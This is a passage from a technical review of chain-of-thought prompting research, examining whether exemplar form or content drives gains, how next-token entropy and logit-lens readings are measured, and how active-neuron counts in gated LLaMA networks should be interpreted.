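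The invalid exemplars in the other study were worse than that. In one of them, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The correct solution adds 32 and 42 to get 74 and subtracts 35. Wang and colleagues instead wrote that the sister has 10 more than Leah, added 35 to get 45, and subtracted a 6 that comes from nowhere to reach the correct answer of 39. With every exemplar spoiled like this, text-davinci-002 still kept 73% of its gain. (Wang and colleagues speak of retaining over 80% of the *performance*, which sounds better because it includes the questions that the model could answer without any steps.)

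The model didn't copy the unsound reasoning in its exemplars. Wang and colleagues read its outputs and found that when the answer was right, the steps leading to it were almost always valid. The outputs looked much like those from ordinary exemplars and contained the same kinds of mistakes. Yang and colleagues conclude from this line of work that *generated* steps can be logically flawed and still be effective as long as they keep to the structure, but the evidence from Wang and colleagues points the other way.

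Two other rows of the table are hard to reconcile with the idea that form is enough. Exemplars with unrelated numbers and wording still start from some quantities, apply operations to derive new ones and end with an answer phrase, yet accuracy with them was 11.0%, below the direct-answer level. Defenders of the template account could count starting from the quantities in the question as part of the template. That seems fair, but a template that requires starting with the relevant quantities and putting the steps in a usable order is close to a description of how to solve the problem.

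PaLM's result with equation-only exemplars is even clearer. In one question, a pet shop has 5 dogs, 2 cats and 10 birds, and the model must find the total number of legs. After equation-only exemplars, it wrote 5 + 2 + 10 = 17 and answered 17, which would pass every check in the adherence score. After ordinary exemplars, it first wrote how many legs each kind of animal has, then reached the correct total of 48. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh did not measure adherence, so we don't know how many of the equation-only outputs would pass. If most would, as seems likely from the examples they print, PaLM followed the template closely but answered only 10% of the questions correctly.

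False content can also do harm. On Sports, PaLM scored 71.1% with direct answers and 93.7% with ordinary steps. When the exemplars assigned the activities to the wrong sports, it scored 46.0%, slightly worse than guessing. This is probably because the model infers the rule (answer yes if the player and the activity belong to the same sport) mainly from the exemplars, and when their facts are false, the rule no longer fits their answers. In arithmetic, the model doesn't need the exemplars to identify the task, so a wrong sum in one of them doesn't obscure it.

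Accuracy on Sports fell sharply, to 68.3%, when Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh rewrote the steps in the inverted word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, even though the facts were still true. A model that follows this style has to write "A baseball player" before the player's name. Accuracy may have fallen because such sentences are rare in training text, or equally because the model had to commit to a sport before writing the name that would help it recall the sport. GSM8K accuracy fell much less in the same style, from 27.4% to 23.2%, perhaps because the equations kept their normal order.

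Critics objected that these experiments covered only a few fairly easy tasks. In *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023) responded by using BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 tasks chosen because earlier models did worse on them than the average human rater. They tested one model, OpenAI's Codex, with three exemplars per task. Averaged over the tasks, invalid exemplars did almost as well as valid ones and better than answers alone, although the ranking varied a lot from task to task.

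While preparing the prompts, Schaeffer and colleagues noticed that at least three of the published "valid" sets already contained errors. One multiplied −61 by −3 and got 123 instead of 183, and the model evidently performed well despite that error too.

"Invalid" in this experiment covers some fairly mild damage. The exemplar for Boolean expressions claims that "not not True" reduces to "not True" because English doesn't allow multiple negatives, which is nonsense. But it begins with a correct reminder to evaluate brackets first and to apply "not" before "and" and "or". Codex could have learned the procedure from the reminder and ignored the nonsense. Schaeffer and colleagues also didn't examine whether the steps that Codex went on to write were valid, so their results leave open whether it repaired the logic as text-davinci-002 did. (Later work, which other sections cover, looks at how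 altered exemplars affect neurons and at which attention heads read from the exemplars.)

### Structure and content in training data

The same question arises when developers train a model on worked solutions instead of putting a few in the prompt. Yang and colleagues cite one such experiment to support the template account. Researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on about 17,000 long solutions. Accuracy barely fell when the solutions had wrong answers or lacked the usual reasoning keywords, but it fell significantly when the researchers shuffled or deleted steps.

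The researchers described this as structure mattering more than content. By structure they meant that each step follows from earlier ones, which the adherence score doesn't measure. A shuffled solution still contains new numbers and can still end in "the answer is", so it would score as well as an intact one. The result fits better with Wang and colleagues' finding about order than with a fixed answer template. It is also a reason to doubt the keyword count, since the words that supposedly carry the template turned out to be unnecessary.

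*Shape of Thought* (2025) proposes two reasons why training a model on solutions with wrong final answers can help. Solutions written by a language model may be closer to what the trained model would write itself, and a solution with a wrong final answer often contains many valid steps. To test the first reason, the researchers had a language model paraphrase human-written solutions, and training on the paraphrases improved performance. To test the second, they trained models on solutions with more and more errors to see how many the models could tolerate. The experiments covered models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on mathematics, algorithmic puzzles and code. The paraphrasing result gives some evidence that form matters, because the wording changed while the reasoning was meant to stay the same. But the form that helped was the one most familiar to the model, which need not be the form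 of any particular exemplar.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), who did not develop the adherence score, argue in *The Emperor's New Reasoning* that supervised fine-tuning on mathematics teaches models to imitate a format more than to understand the problems. They cite how easily small changes to the input disrupt the fine-tuned models. These findings, like those on models trained to reason, may not apply to chain-of-thought prompting.

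### What exemplars do for recent models

The models used in the experiments of 2022 and 2023 needed a good deal of help from the prompt, and newer models need less. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) compares exemplars with the step-by-step instruction alone in several recent open models on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder set of competition problems. The researchers first corrected a bias in widely used evaluation software that seriously underestimated accuracy on GSM8K when the prompt had no exemplars. After the correction, the models reasoned well without exemplars, and adding exemplars mainly brought the output into the expected format.

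This result confirms the template account's claim that exemplars shape the form of the answer, but it also strengthens the objection from Kojima and colleagues' results, since newer models too can do without exemplars. The evaluation bias could also affect the GSM8K correlations. When software fails to credit correct answers in an unexpected format, prompts that induce the expected format will seem to improve reasoning more than they do. Yang and colleagues' adherence score is higher when an output contains the phrase that makes its answer easy to find, so anyone repeating their analysis should check a sample of the answers marked wrong by hand.

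Properties other than template adherence also predict accuracy. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) compares reasoning styles on GSM8K, using Google's Gemma-3 models with 1 and 4 billion parameters. For each style, it measures the task's intrinsic dimensionality, which is the smallest number of model dimensions needed to reach a given accuracy. More effective styles had lower dimensionality, and the correlation was again strong. Many properties of a good solution probably correlate with accuracy, and a high correlation for one doesn't rule out the others.

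### A test that would separate form from reasoning

Following the template may cause the gain, or reasoning may produce both the template and the right answer. To tell which, an experimenter has to vary the form and the content of the written steps independently. This requires controlling the text that the model answers from, because if only the examples in the prompt are changed, the model may correct the reasoning before it answers.

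In the exemplar about bagels, for instance, Olivia has 23 dollars and buys five bagels at 3 dollars each, leaving 23 − 15 = 8 dollars. The experimenter could paste in only the first step, so that the model can't copy the answer, and then make it give a number immediately after a neutral label such as "Dollars left:".

| Pasted text | Usual form? | Useful content? | If form causes the gain | If reasoning causes the gain |
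|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olivia had 23 dollars. 5 × 3 = 15. | Yes | Yes | High accuracy | High accuracy |
| Bagels fifteen, out of twenty-three | No | Yes | Low | High |
| Olivia had 23 dollars. 5 + 23 = 28. | Yes | No | High | Low |
| Bagels twenty-eight, out of twenty-three | No | No | Low | Low |

The second and third rows distinguish the two accounts. If both are partly right, accuracy in those rows would fall between their predictions, and the sizes of the two effects could be compared. The test needs many questions that the model usually gets wrong when it answers directly. Otherwise, the model could ignore the pasted text and still be right. The neutral label makes the answer equally easy to extract in all four rows.

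In longer solutions, it is harder to know which steps the answer depends on. *KisMATH* (2025) provides 1,671 mathematics problems, each with an automatically extracted graph showing which parts of a written solution depend on which. In tests on 15 open models, the steps in these graphs contributed causally to the final answer. An experimenter could use the graphs to change a number the answer depends on in one run and a number it doesn't depend on in another, keeping the sentence pattern and closing phrase the same. If the template account is right, the two changes should do about equally little harm.

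## Measuring whether the prompt narrows the model's next-token probabilities

Yang and colleagues think the answer template works by narrowing what the model is likely to write next. To test this, they examined what they call the projection stage, where the unembedding and the softmax produce the next-token probabilities. They measured the probabilities of the tokens in the closing phrase, and then how the model spread its probability over the possible answers.

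### Probabilities in the closing phrase

For each prompt type, Yang and colleagues collected the probabilities of the tokens in "answer is ...", starting with $p(\text{answer})$ and $p(\text{is})$ and running on into the answer. They plotted them with a kernel density estimate, which is a smoothed histogram:

$$\hat f(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{1}{h\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-p_j)^2}{2h^2}\right).$$

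The function $\hat f$ is the average of $n$ bell curves, one centred on each collected probability $p_j$. The bandwidth $h$ sets their width. A tall peak near 1 means the model assigned a probability close to 1 to most of the tokens it wrote.

In three Gemma2 models and LLaMA2-13B, next-token probabilities were higher and more concentrated in the step-by-step runs than in the direct-answer runs. The heights of the peaks in the plots aren't reliable, because the plots smooth the data with bell curves, and a curve centred on 1 has half its area above 1, where no probability can fall. The plots stop at 1, so they omit that area and understate the density near 1, where the step-by-step values cluster. This error would tend to hide the difference between the runs, so it can't explain why the difference appears.

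A bigger problem is that the estimate mixes the stock words with the answer itself. In their 2024 version, which helps separate the two, Yang and colleagues report that under the direct prompt "the answer is" gets high probabilities and the answer that follows gets a much lower one. This drop disappears under the step-by-step prompt. So most of the difference probably comes from the answer tokens, and the mismatch between "So the answer is" and "The answer is" in the two prompts may matter less than it first seems.

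The 2024 version also reports a result that doesn't fit general narrowing. On GSM8K, the average token probability was about 0.95 in direct answers and 0.85 in step-by-step ones, with sharp drops during the steps. The tokens with the lowest probability relative to their neighbours included full stops, "So", "the" and several digits. These averages cover different kinds of text, so they don't show that the prompt makes the model less certain of any given token. But they make it hard to accept the 2025 version's statement that CoT prompting concentrates probability "at each step of generation", since the closing phrase covers only the last of those steps.

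### Entropy over the answer options

The second measurement uses entropy,

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \log p_i ,$$

at the position where the model is about to give its answer. Yang and colleagues used the three datasets with a fixed set of one-token answers: AQuA, with options a to e, and Sports and Coin Flip, with yes and no. They took the $k$ most probable tokens, where $k$ is the number of options, and rescaled their probabilities to sum to 1. These tokens turned out to be exactly the answer options.

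With natural logarithms, the entropy over five options works out like this:

| Probabilities of the five options | Entropy |
|---|---|
| 0.20 each | $\ln 5 = 1.61$ |
| 0.60 for one, 0.10 for each of the others | 1.23 |
| 0.96 for one, 0.01 for each of the others | $0.04 + 0.18 = 0.22$ |

With two options, the maximum entropy is $\ln 2 = 0.69$, so values for AQuA and Coin Flip aren't directly comparable. Entropy also doesn't depend on which option is the likely one, so a model that puts 0.96 on the wrong letter has the same entropy (0.22) as one that puts it on the right letter.

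The rescaling can hide a low total probability for the five options. Suppose option (b) has a probability of 0.24, the other four have 0.0025 each, and the remaining 0.75 is spread thinly over thousands of other tokens. After rescaling, (b) has 0.96 and the entropy is again 0.22, although the model had only a 24% chance of writing (b). Anyone repeating the measurement should report the total probability of the options alongside the entropy.

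Entropy was substantially lower in the step-by-step runs, and correct answers had lower entropy than wrong ones. Yang and colleagues plotted both results but didn't publish averages. Because the step-by-step runs contain more correct answers, their average entropy would be lower even if the prompt didn't otherwise affect certainty. For example, if correct answers always had an entropy of 0.2 and wrong ones 1.0, the rise in LLaMA3.1-8B's accuracy on AQuA from 31.1% to 49.6% would alone lower the average from 0.75 to 0.60.

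Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, tested seven models, from Mistral-7B to GPT-4o, on the more than 15,000 questions of MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, and analyzed correct and wrong answers separately. All seven models gave their chosen option a higher average probability when they reasoned first, and the increase was larger for wrong answers than for correct ones. This difference may be partly a ceiling effect, since the probabilities of correct answers were already high and had less room to rise.

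Fu and colleagues also picked out the questions on which a model chose the same option with and without the reasoning steps. Accuracy on those questions is the same in both runs, so only the model's confidence can differ. They measured the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. The error rose for all seven models, from 0.06 to 0.21 for LLaMA3.1-8B and from 0.07 to 0.09 for GPT-4o. The steps made the models more confident on these questions without changing their answers, so this kind of narrowing can't be what raises accuracy.

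### Certainty that the written steps supply

The answer slot measures different things in the two runs. In a direct-answer run, the entropy there covers all the model's uncertainty about the answer. In a step-by-step run, it covers only what is left once the steps are on the page. If $x$ is the prompt and question, $r$ the written steps and $a$ the answer, then

$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\, p(a \mid x, r).$$

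Suppose a model that samples its text writes "20 − 12 = 8" in half its runs and "20 + 12 = 32" in the other half, then gives a probability of 0.99 to whichever number it has written. The entropy at the answer slot is about 0.06 in every run, but across many runs the answers still split evenly between 8 and 32, an entropy of 0.69. The uncertainty has only moved to an earlier token, where the model chose between minus and plus.

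A fairer measurement would sample many complete solutions and compute the entropy of their final answers. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, did something similar with open models that answer questions about images. When the models reasoned first, the probabilities of their answer tokens predicted correctness less well, even where accuracy improved. Agreement among ten sampled answers still predicted it well. In one example, a model gives a length as 3 inches, both with and without steps, when the correct answer is 2. As the steps converge on 3, the model's confidence in that answer rises above its level without steps. Length alone doesn't explain this rise, because longer reasoning went with lower confidence on average.

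Some of the certainty may come from copying a written result, such as the "= 8" in the lollipop run. Two experiments from 2026 show that models rely heavily on answers already in the text. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) examines studies that insert errors into written steps and measure the loss of accuracy. When the researchers deleted only the closing answer statement from GSM8K solutions, a 3-billion-parameter model's sensitivity to errors near the end fell almost twentyfold. Much of the apparent reliance on the last steps was therefore reliance on the sentence that gives the answer.

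Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, deleted the earlier statements of the answer as well as the final one. They first gave small models their own solutions without the final boxed answer and asked for the answer again. A 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model answered 75.5% of GSM8K problems correctly. When they also removed the last sentence and every other occurrence of the correct answer, its accuracy fell to 41.2%. For an ordinary instruction-tuned model of the same size, accuracy fell from 68.8% to 49.5%.

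These drops probably overstate the copying, because the deletions also remove part of the calculation. In the lollipop solution they would remove the 8 from "20 − 12 = 8", so the model would have to redo the subtraction. On the other hand, the deletions would miss a paraphrased answer. Both experiments measured accuracy, so they don't show how much of the fall in *entropy* comes from copying. One could measure that by computing the entropy at "The answer is" with and without the written result.

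It would also help to measure confidence where the result first appears, because the model has no earlier copy to repeat. *TERMINATOR* (2026) did this for models trained to reason. Averaged over many solutions, confidence spiked where the final answer first appeared in the reasoning, with no consistent pattern elsewhere. But once a model has written "20 − 12 =", the only sensible continuation is 8, so its confidence there shows that it can subtract, not how it knew that subtraction was the right operation.

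### Step-by-step answers found by changing the decoding

The prompt may affect the first token of the reply more than the last. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, Wang and Zhou (2024) gave models only a question in the format "Q: [question] A:". Greedy decoding usually produced an immediate answer. They then started the reply with each of the ten most probable first tokens in turn and decoded greedily from there. Some of these replies worked through the problem in steps, although the prompt had not asked for them.

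One question asks for the total price of Kylar's 16 glasses if a glass costs $5 and every second glass costs 60% of that. Google's PaLM-2 Large answered 60 when its response began with the most probable first token. When it began with the tenth most probable, the model calculated a full price of $80 for the 16 glasses, subtracted $16 for the discount and correctly answered 64.

Wang and Zhou measured confidence as the gap between the two most probable tokens, averaged over the set $A$ of answer positions:

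$$\Delta = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{t \in A}\left(p_t^{(1)} - p_t^{(2)}\right).$$

The gap was 0.029 for the wrong answer, 60, and 0.994 for 64, which the model reached in steps. On the first 100 GSM8K questions, the reply with the largest gap contained steps 88% of the time, and picking that reply raised accuracy from 44% to 72%. Picking the reply with the highest overall probability lowered accuracy to 37%, so the model doesn't ordinarily assign higher probability to replies with steps. Over the whole test set, picking by the gap raised PaLM-2 Large's accuracy from 34.8% to 63.2%, compared with 75.1% for the usual step-by-step instruction.

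The copying objection applies to some of these gaps. The Kylar solution contains "80 − 16 = 64" just before the final 64, so the model could have copied it. The objection is weaker for the question of whether Nicolas Cage was born in an even or an odd year. The model chose "odd" with a gap of 0.117 when it answered at once, but "even" with a gap of 0.949 when its reply began with the year 1964. The reply gave the year without saying whether it was even, so the model's certainty came from using the year as an intermediate result rather than from copying the answer.

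The size of the gap also depends on which tokens count as the answer. *GCoT-Decoding* (2026) tested a variant that appends "So the answer is:" to each reply and measures the model's confidence in what follows. This often removed most of the advantage over greedy decoding on GSM8K, and it lowered scores on the Sports task by 5 to 12 points. Yang and colleagues' density estimate also takes its data from this phrase.

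Wang and Zhou's results suggest a better version of the narrowing account. A CoT prompt may raise the probability of first tokens that lead into steps, such as "Jason", and lower that of tokens that lead straight to an answer. This would reorder the candidates, which is the only way to change the output under greedy decoding. The reordering would occur at the last token of the question, where the step-by-step and direct-answer runs can be compared fairly. Neither the density estimate nor the answer-slot entropy covers that position.

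Results from ordinary sampling also fit this version. Without a CoT prompt, PaLM-2 Large scored only 40.6% on GSM8K by majority vote over ten sampled replies, because the first token nearly always committed the model to a direct answer.

Starting the model off well isn't enough for every task, though. On coin-flip questions with two possible flips, Wang and Zhou's method raised accuracy from 70% to 94%, but with four it raised accuracy only from 48% to 55%. The model could usually find the correct steps when a problem took one or two, but it struggled with three or more. Wang and Zhou think that on such tasks worked exemplars teach the model a procedure, such as writing down the state after every step, which a shift in the first token's probabilities can't supply.

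### High-entropy tokens within the steps

Some evidence points against the idea that reasoning steps go better when the next-token probabilities are more concentrated, which we might expect if CoT prompting worked by narrowing them. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, recorded over a million tokens that Qwen3-8B generated in its reasoning mode on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Entropy, a measure of uncertainty about the next token, was below 0.01 at about half the positions. It was above 0.672, roughly the uncertainty of a coin toss between two tokens, at only a fifth. The highest-entropy tokens were often words that direct the reasoning, such as "wait", "however", "thus" and "suppose". The lowest-entropy tokens were word endings and pieces of code or formulas. Wang and colleagues call the high-entropy positions forks.

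They then changed the entropy at the forks and elsewhere separately, by dividing the scores by a temperature $T$ before the softmax. A temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution and one above 1 flattens it, but neither changes how the tokens rank by probability. Sharpening the distribution at the forks hurt accuracy much more than sharpening it elsewhere. Flattening it at the forks moderately improved accuracy, whereas flattening it elsewhere could turn the output into nonsense.

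This experiment intervenes directly on narrowing, so it is more informative than the entropy plots. It shows that extra certainty doesn't help everywhere in a solution. But the model was trained to reason and sampled its text, while Yang and colleagues used greedy decoding, where temperature has no effect. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites contrary evidence from Agarwal and colleagues, who improved a model's reasoning by training it to lower its entropy, without labelled answers. The two findings don't strictly conflict, because training can change which token is most likely.

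Average entropy over a whole solution can be misleading because so few tokens are uncertain. According to *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026), the 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy add almost nothing to the total, and transition words add the most. The average therefore roughly reflects how often transition words appear. A prompt that led a model to write "so" and "then" more often could raise it without increasing the model's uncertainty about the arithmetic.

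Papamichalis and Ruane give an exact way to separate the two. Let $s$ be the total probability of connectives and formatting tokens at some position. Then

$$H = H_b(s) + s\,H_{\text{conn}} + (1-s)\,H_{\text{cont}},$$

where $H_b(s)$ is the uncertainty about whether a connective comes next at all, $H_{\text{conn}}$ the uncertainty about which connective, and $H_{\text{cont}}$ the uncertainty about which other token. Suppose the next sentence of the lollipop solution might begin with "So" (0.25), "Then" (0.25) or directly with "20" (0.5). The entropy is 1.04, yet $H_{\text{cont}}$ is zero because the only content on offer is 20. If the model is then split evenly between "−" and "+", the entropy is only 0.69, and all of it concerns the content. Ranking positions by plain entropy would put the trivial choice of wording first.

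In models trained on mathematics or distilled from a reasoning model (trained on its output), connectives and formatting accounted for 26% to 41% of the fifth of positions where the next token was most uncertain, compared with at most 3% in the older GPT-2 and Pythia models. Even in the newer models, then, most of these positions involved other kinds of tokens. The choice of connective was still informative about the content that followed. In the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, it carried 0.81 nats of information about the next content token (a nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural).

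*Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) describes a method for choosing where to branch into alternative solutions. On AIME problems, the chosen tokens were mostly variables, digits and operators, and 83% of the branching points on the 2024 set fell in the middle of a key step or right after one. The method wasn't designed to list every uncertain token, which may partly explain why these tokens differ from the connectives Wang and colleagues identified.

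Low entropy doesn't mean a token is unimportant either. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested six reasoning models by having them answer from only part of their own written reasoning. Keeping high-entropy or low-entropy sentences worked no better than keeping random ones. In mathematics, numbers carry much of the content but tend to have low entropy, partly because there are only ten digits to choose from once the context calls for a number. We would therefore expect low entropy at a digit with any prompt.

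None of these studies compares a CoT prompt with a direct one at matched positions, so they can't show how much of the pattern the prompt causes. They do rule out the idea that next-token probabilities narrow steadily from the first token of a good solution to the last.

### The same projection at earlier layers

Everything so far uses the model's final probabilities. The logit lens, which Brauer and colleagues used to follow intermediate values through filler tokens, applies the same projection to an earlier layer. *FlexModel* (2023) gives the formula as

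$$\mathrm{LogitLens}_l(h^l) = \mathrm{LayerNorm}(h^l)\,W_U,$$

where $h^l$ is the residual-stream vector after layer $l$, LayerNorm is the model's final normalisation and $W_U$ is the unembedding. A softmax then gives probabilities. At the "is" in "So the answer is", an experimenter can read off the probability of 8 and the entropy after every layer, and see how far into the network the distribution becomes concentrated. (Later experiments use such readings to ask when an answer first becomes readable inside the model.)

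The model learned $W_U$ for the last layer only. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the lens works well in roughly the final third of a network, but in early layers it often gives gibberish or very spread-out distributions, because the vectors there aren't yet in the form that the unembedding uses. High entropy at layer 2 may therefore only mean that the lens doesn't work there. A fall in entropy from layer to layer can also come from a change in the vector's format alone, even if the model is no closer to settling on a token.

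Belrose and colleagues report a second distortion in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023). In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens systematically favoured some tokens over others until the very end of the network. If digits were among the favoured tokens, an answer such as 8 would seem to emerge earlier than it does. Taking the same reading on a different problem would expose this, because the bias would appear there too.

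Their remedy, the tuned lens, trains a separate linear correction for each layer so that its output comes as close as possible to the model's final distribution. It predicts the next token better than the plain lens and often finds information in earlier layers. But because it is trained to match the final output, it may pick up early signals that correlate with the answer even if the model doesn't use them. Probes have the same weakness. The choice between the two lenses may not always matter. In an exploratory check on 100 yes-or-no questions, *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found that they gave similar results.

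## Counting active neurons with and without written steps

After examining the text and the probabilities, Yang and colleagues counted how many feed-forward neurons are active when a model works in steps and when it answers directly.

They treat a neuron as active if its activation is above zero. For layer $l$ and generated token $t$, the count is

$$A_t^{(l)} = \sum_{j=1}^{d_1} \mathbb{1}\!\left[a_{t,j}^{(l)} > 0\right],$$

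where $a_{t,j}^{(l)}$ is the activation of neuron $j$, $d_1$ is the number of neurons in the layer, and the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. Adding up the layers and averaging over all $T$ generated tokens gives one number per run:

$$\bar{A} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{l=1}^{L} A_t^{(l)}.$$

The comparison between layers uses each layer's average count of active neurons for step-by-step answers minus its average for direct answers. A negative difference means the layer had fewer active neurons when the model worked in steps.

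### Fewer active neurons overall, more in some late layers

On AQuA, LLaMA3.1-70B had about 820,000 active neurons per token in direct answers and about 790,000 in step-by-step ones. These are 35.7% and 34.4% of the model's 2,293,760 neurons, which are spread across 80 layers of 28,672. The difference averages about 375 neurons per layer. Yang and colleagues report that counts on the other datasets were also generally lower in step-by-step answers.

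The largest differences were in the last third of the layers. There, CoT reduced the number of active neurons on GSM8K and Bamboogle, where the answer can be any number or name, and increased it on Coin Flip, AQuA and Sports, where the model picks from fixed options. Yang and colleagues suggest that CoT acts as a "pruner" on open-answer tasks, because the written steps let the model focus on a few relevant features, and as an "amplifier" on fixed-option tasks, because it gets the model to weigh the features of every option.

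AQuA doesn't fit these labels well. With CoT, the 70B model had more active neurons in its late layers but 30,000 fewer overall, so the count in the earlier layers must have fallen by more than 30,000. The labels can only describe the late layers, and the abstract's statement that CoT increases activation on closed-domain tasks is too broad.

The two groups of tasks differ in more than the form of the answer. GSM8K solutions are full of numbers, while Coin Flip and Sports solutions contain few. AQuA and GSM8K make the most informative pair because both consist of mathematics problems, but AQuA's answers are letters in brackets. AQuA also has more algebra, so a cleaner test would add five answer options to the GSM8K questions. If the form of the answer is what matters, the late-layer difference should turn from negative to positive even though the arithmetic hasn't changed.

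Yang and colleagues also found larger layer differences in larger models. Some of this increase comes from wider layers. A layer of the 70B model has 3.5 times as many neurons as the 8,192 in a layer of LLaMA3.2-3B, so the same change in the share of active neurons produces a difference 3.5 times as large. Dividing each difference by the layer's width would remove this effect.

### The opposite result in 2024

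In the December 2024 version, Yang and colleagues reported that CoT prompting activated more neurons. They tested three Gemma2 models and LLaMA2-13B on 50 questions per dataset. For the last 20 layers, they reported the activation range, which is the share of neurons with activations above zero, and the activation intensity, which is the average activation of those neurons. With CoT prompting, the range was broader and the intensity lower, and the range grew most clearly in the final layer. They took this as partial support for the idea that CoT prompting makes a model retrieve more of what it learned in training.

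Likely causes of the reversal are the different models, the full test sets, and the inclusion of all layers in the total. The switch from shares to counts can't explain it, because for any one model the count is the share multiplied by a constant. The late-layer increase on fixed-option tasks agrees with the 2024 result, but the decrease on GSM8K and Bamboogle doesn't. Running the 2025 measurement on the 2024 models would be a good first step toward explaining the reversal.

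The later version also drops intensity, which is useful to report alongside range because the two can offset each other. If 30% of neurons are active with an average activation of 0.40, the total positive activation is the same as with 40% active at 0.30. The second case has a third more active neurons, but this may only mean that many neurons moved from just below zero to just above it.

A higher count of active neurons was interpreted in 2024 as evidence of broader retrieval, and a lower count was interpreted in 2025 as evidence of focus. Both interpretations are possible, but an explanation that would fit either result gets little support from the result observed.

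### How the choice of words can change the average

The two runs contain different kinds of token, which can change the average count by itself. With some invented figures, this effect alone reproduces the AQuA result:

| Kind of token | Active neurons per token, in both runs | Share of direct answer | Share of step-by-step answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing phrase | 830,000 | 80% | 20% |
| Everything else | 780,000 | 20% | 80% |
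| Average over the run | – | 820,000 | 790,000 |

This can happen even when the kinds of token differ only slightly. The gap of 50,000 in the example is about 2% of the model's neurons.

With the data sorted by kind of token, one can split the difference into two parts. Let $s_k$ be the share of tokens of kind $k$ in a run and $m_k$ their average count, with C for the step-by-step run and D for the direct one. Then

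$$\bar{A}_C - \bar{A}_D = \sum_k (s_k^C - s_k^D)\,m_k^D + \sum_k s_k^C\,(m_k^C - m_k^D).$$

The first sum is the effect of the mix of tokens, and the second is the change within each kind of token. In the example, the first sum is −30,000 and the second is zero. The formula requires a direct-answer count for every kind of token, but direct answers contain no plus signs or "therefore". It also assumes that tokens within a kind are comparable, which is doubtful for a kind as broad as "everything else".

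The same problem could produce the contrast between tasks. Late layers do much to determine the next token, so their activity probably depends heavily on which words the model is writing. On Sports, nearly every direct answer is "The answer is yes" or "The answer is no", while on Bamboogle "The answer is" comes before a name. Such differences could change the sign of the late-layer result even if no pruning or amplifying occurs.

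The count also depends on where the run ends. Yang and colleagues describe a limit of 300 tokens but no rule for stopping after the answer. After four questions with answers, a pretrained model will often generate a fifth question. If the average included this extra text, the direct-answer figure would mostly reflect it. Anyone repeating the count should cut both runs off at the end of the answer.

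### A threshold at zero in a gated network

The zero threshold makes good sense for older networks that use the ReLU function, which turns every negative input into exactly zero. A ReLU neuron is either on or off. LLaMA models use a gated design called SwiGLU:

$$f = W_{\text{down}}\left(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\right), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

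The symbol $\odot$ means that the network multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. SiLU leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged and turns negative ones into small negative numbers, never below about −0.28. Each neuron therefore has two candidate "activations", the gate value after SiLU and the product that goes into $W_{\text{down}}$. They can differ in sign:

| Gate input | Up value | Gate after SiLU | Product | Active by gate? | Active by product? |
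|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1.76 | 5.28 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | −3 | 1.76 | −5.28 | Yes | No |
| −2 | 3 | −0.24 | −0.72 | No | No |
| −2 | −3 | −0.24 | 0.72 | No | Yes |

The formula that Yang and colleagues print has no gate matrix, so it doesn't show which quantity they counted. The reported shares of 34% to 36% fit a count of the gate values better than a count of the product of the gate and up values. If the up values are positive about half the time regardless of the gate values, the product will also be positive about half the time, which is well above the reported shares. This isn't conclusive, since the signs of the gate and up values may be related, and the group's released code would be the place to check.

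Neither count is satisfactory. Counting by product leaves out the neuron in the second row, which makes a large negative contribution, and includes the one in the fourth row, whose contribution is about a seventh as large. Counting by gate treats the neurons in the first two rows as the same, although they push the residual stream in opposite directions.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, describe neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fine-tuned version of one of the models that Yang and colleagues tested. The neuron raises the probability of "John" in two unrelated contexts, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so in these cases it adds its output vector with the sign reversed. A count of positive products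 would therefore record the neuron as inactive even though it contributes to the answer.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on. A count of active neurons therefore omits the direction and strength of each vector, which anyone describing a steering experiment would report.

### What single neurons contribute

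Counting active neurons would be more reasonable if individual neurons had no identifiable functions and only their overall activity was meaningful. Several studies from 2026 challenge the view that single neurons are mostly uninterpretable, which many researchers held because the same neuron often responds to unrelated inputs.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata treats the positive and negative sides of each neuron as separate "poles". He estimates that roughly 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7% have two related ones. He warns that the estimate depends on how one treats weak activations. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages, steam engines and technology of the period. With a threshold at zero, a passing mention of a steam engine would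 count as much as the *Titanic*.

Shone and Dunlap examined what a neuron adds to the output rather than what activates it. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. The two approaches can give different results because unrelated inputs can make a neuron add the same word to the output, as with the "John" neuron.

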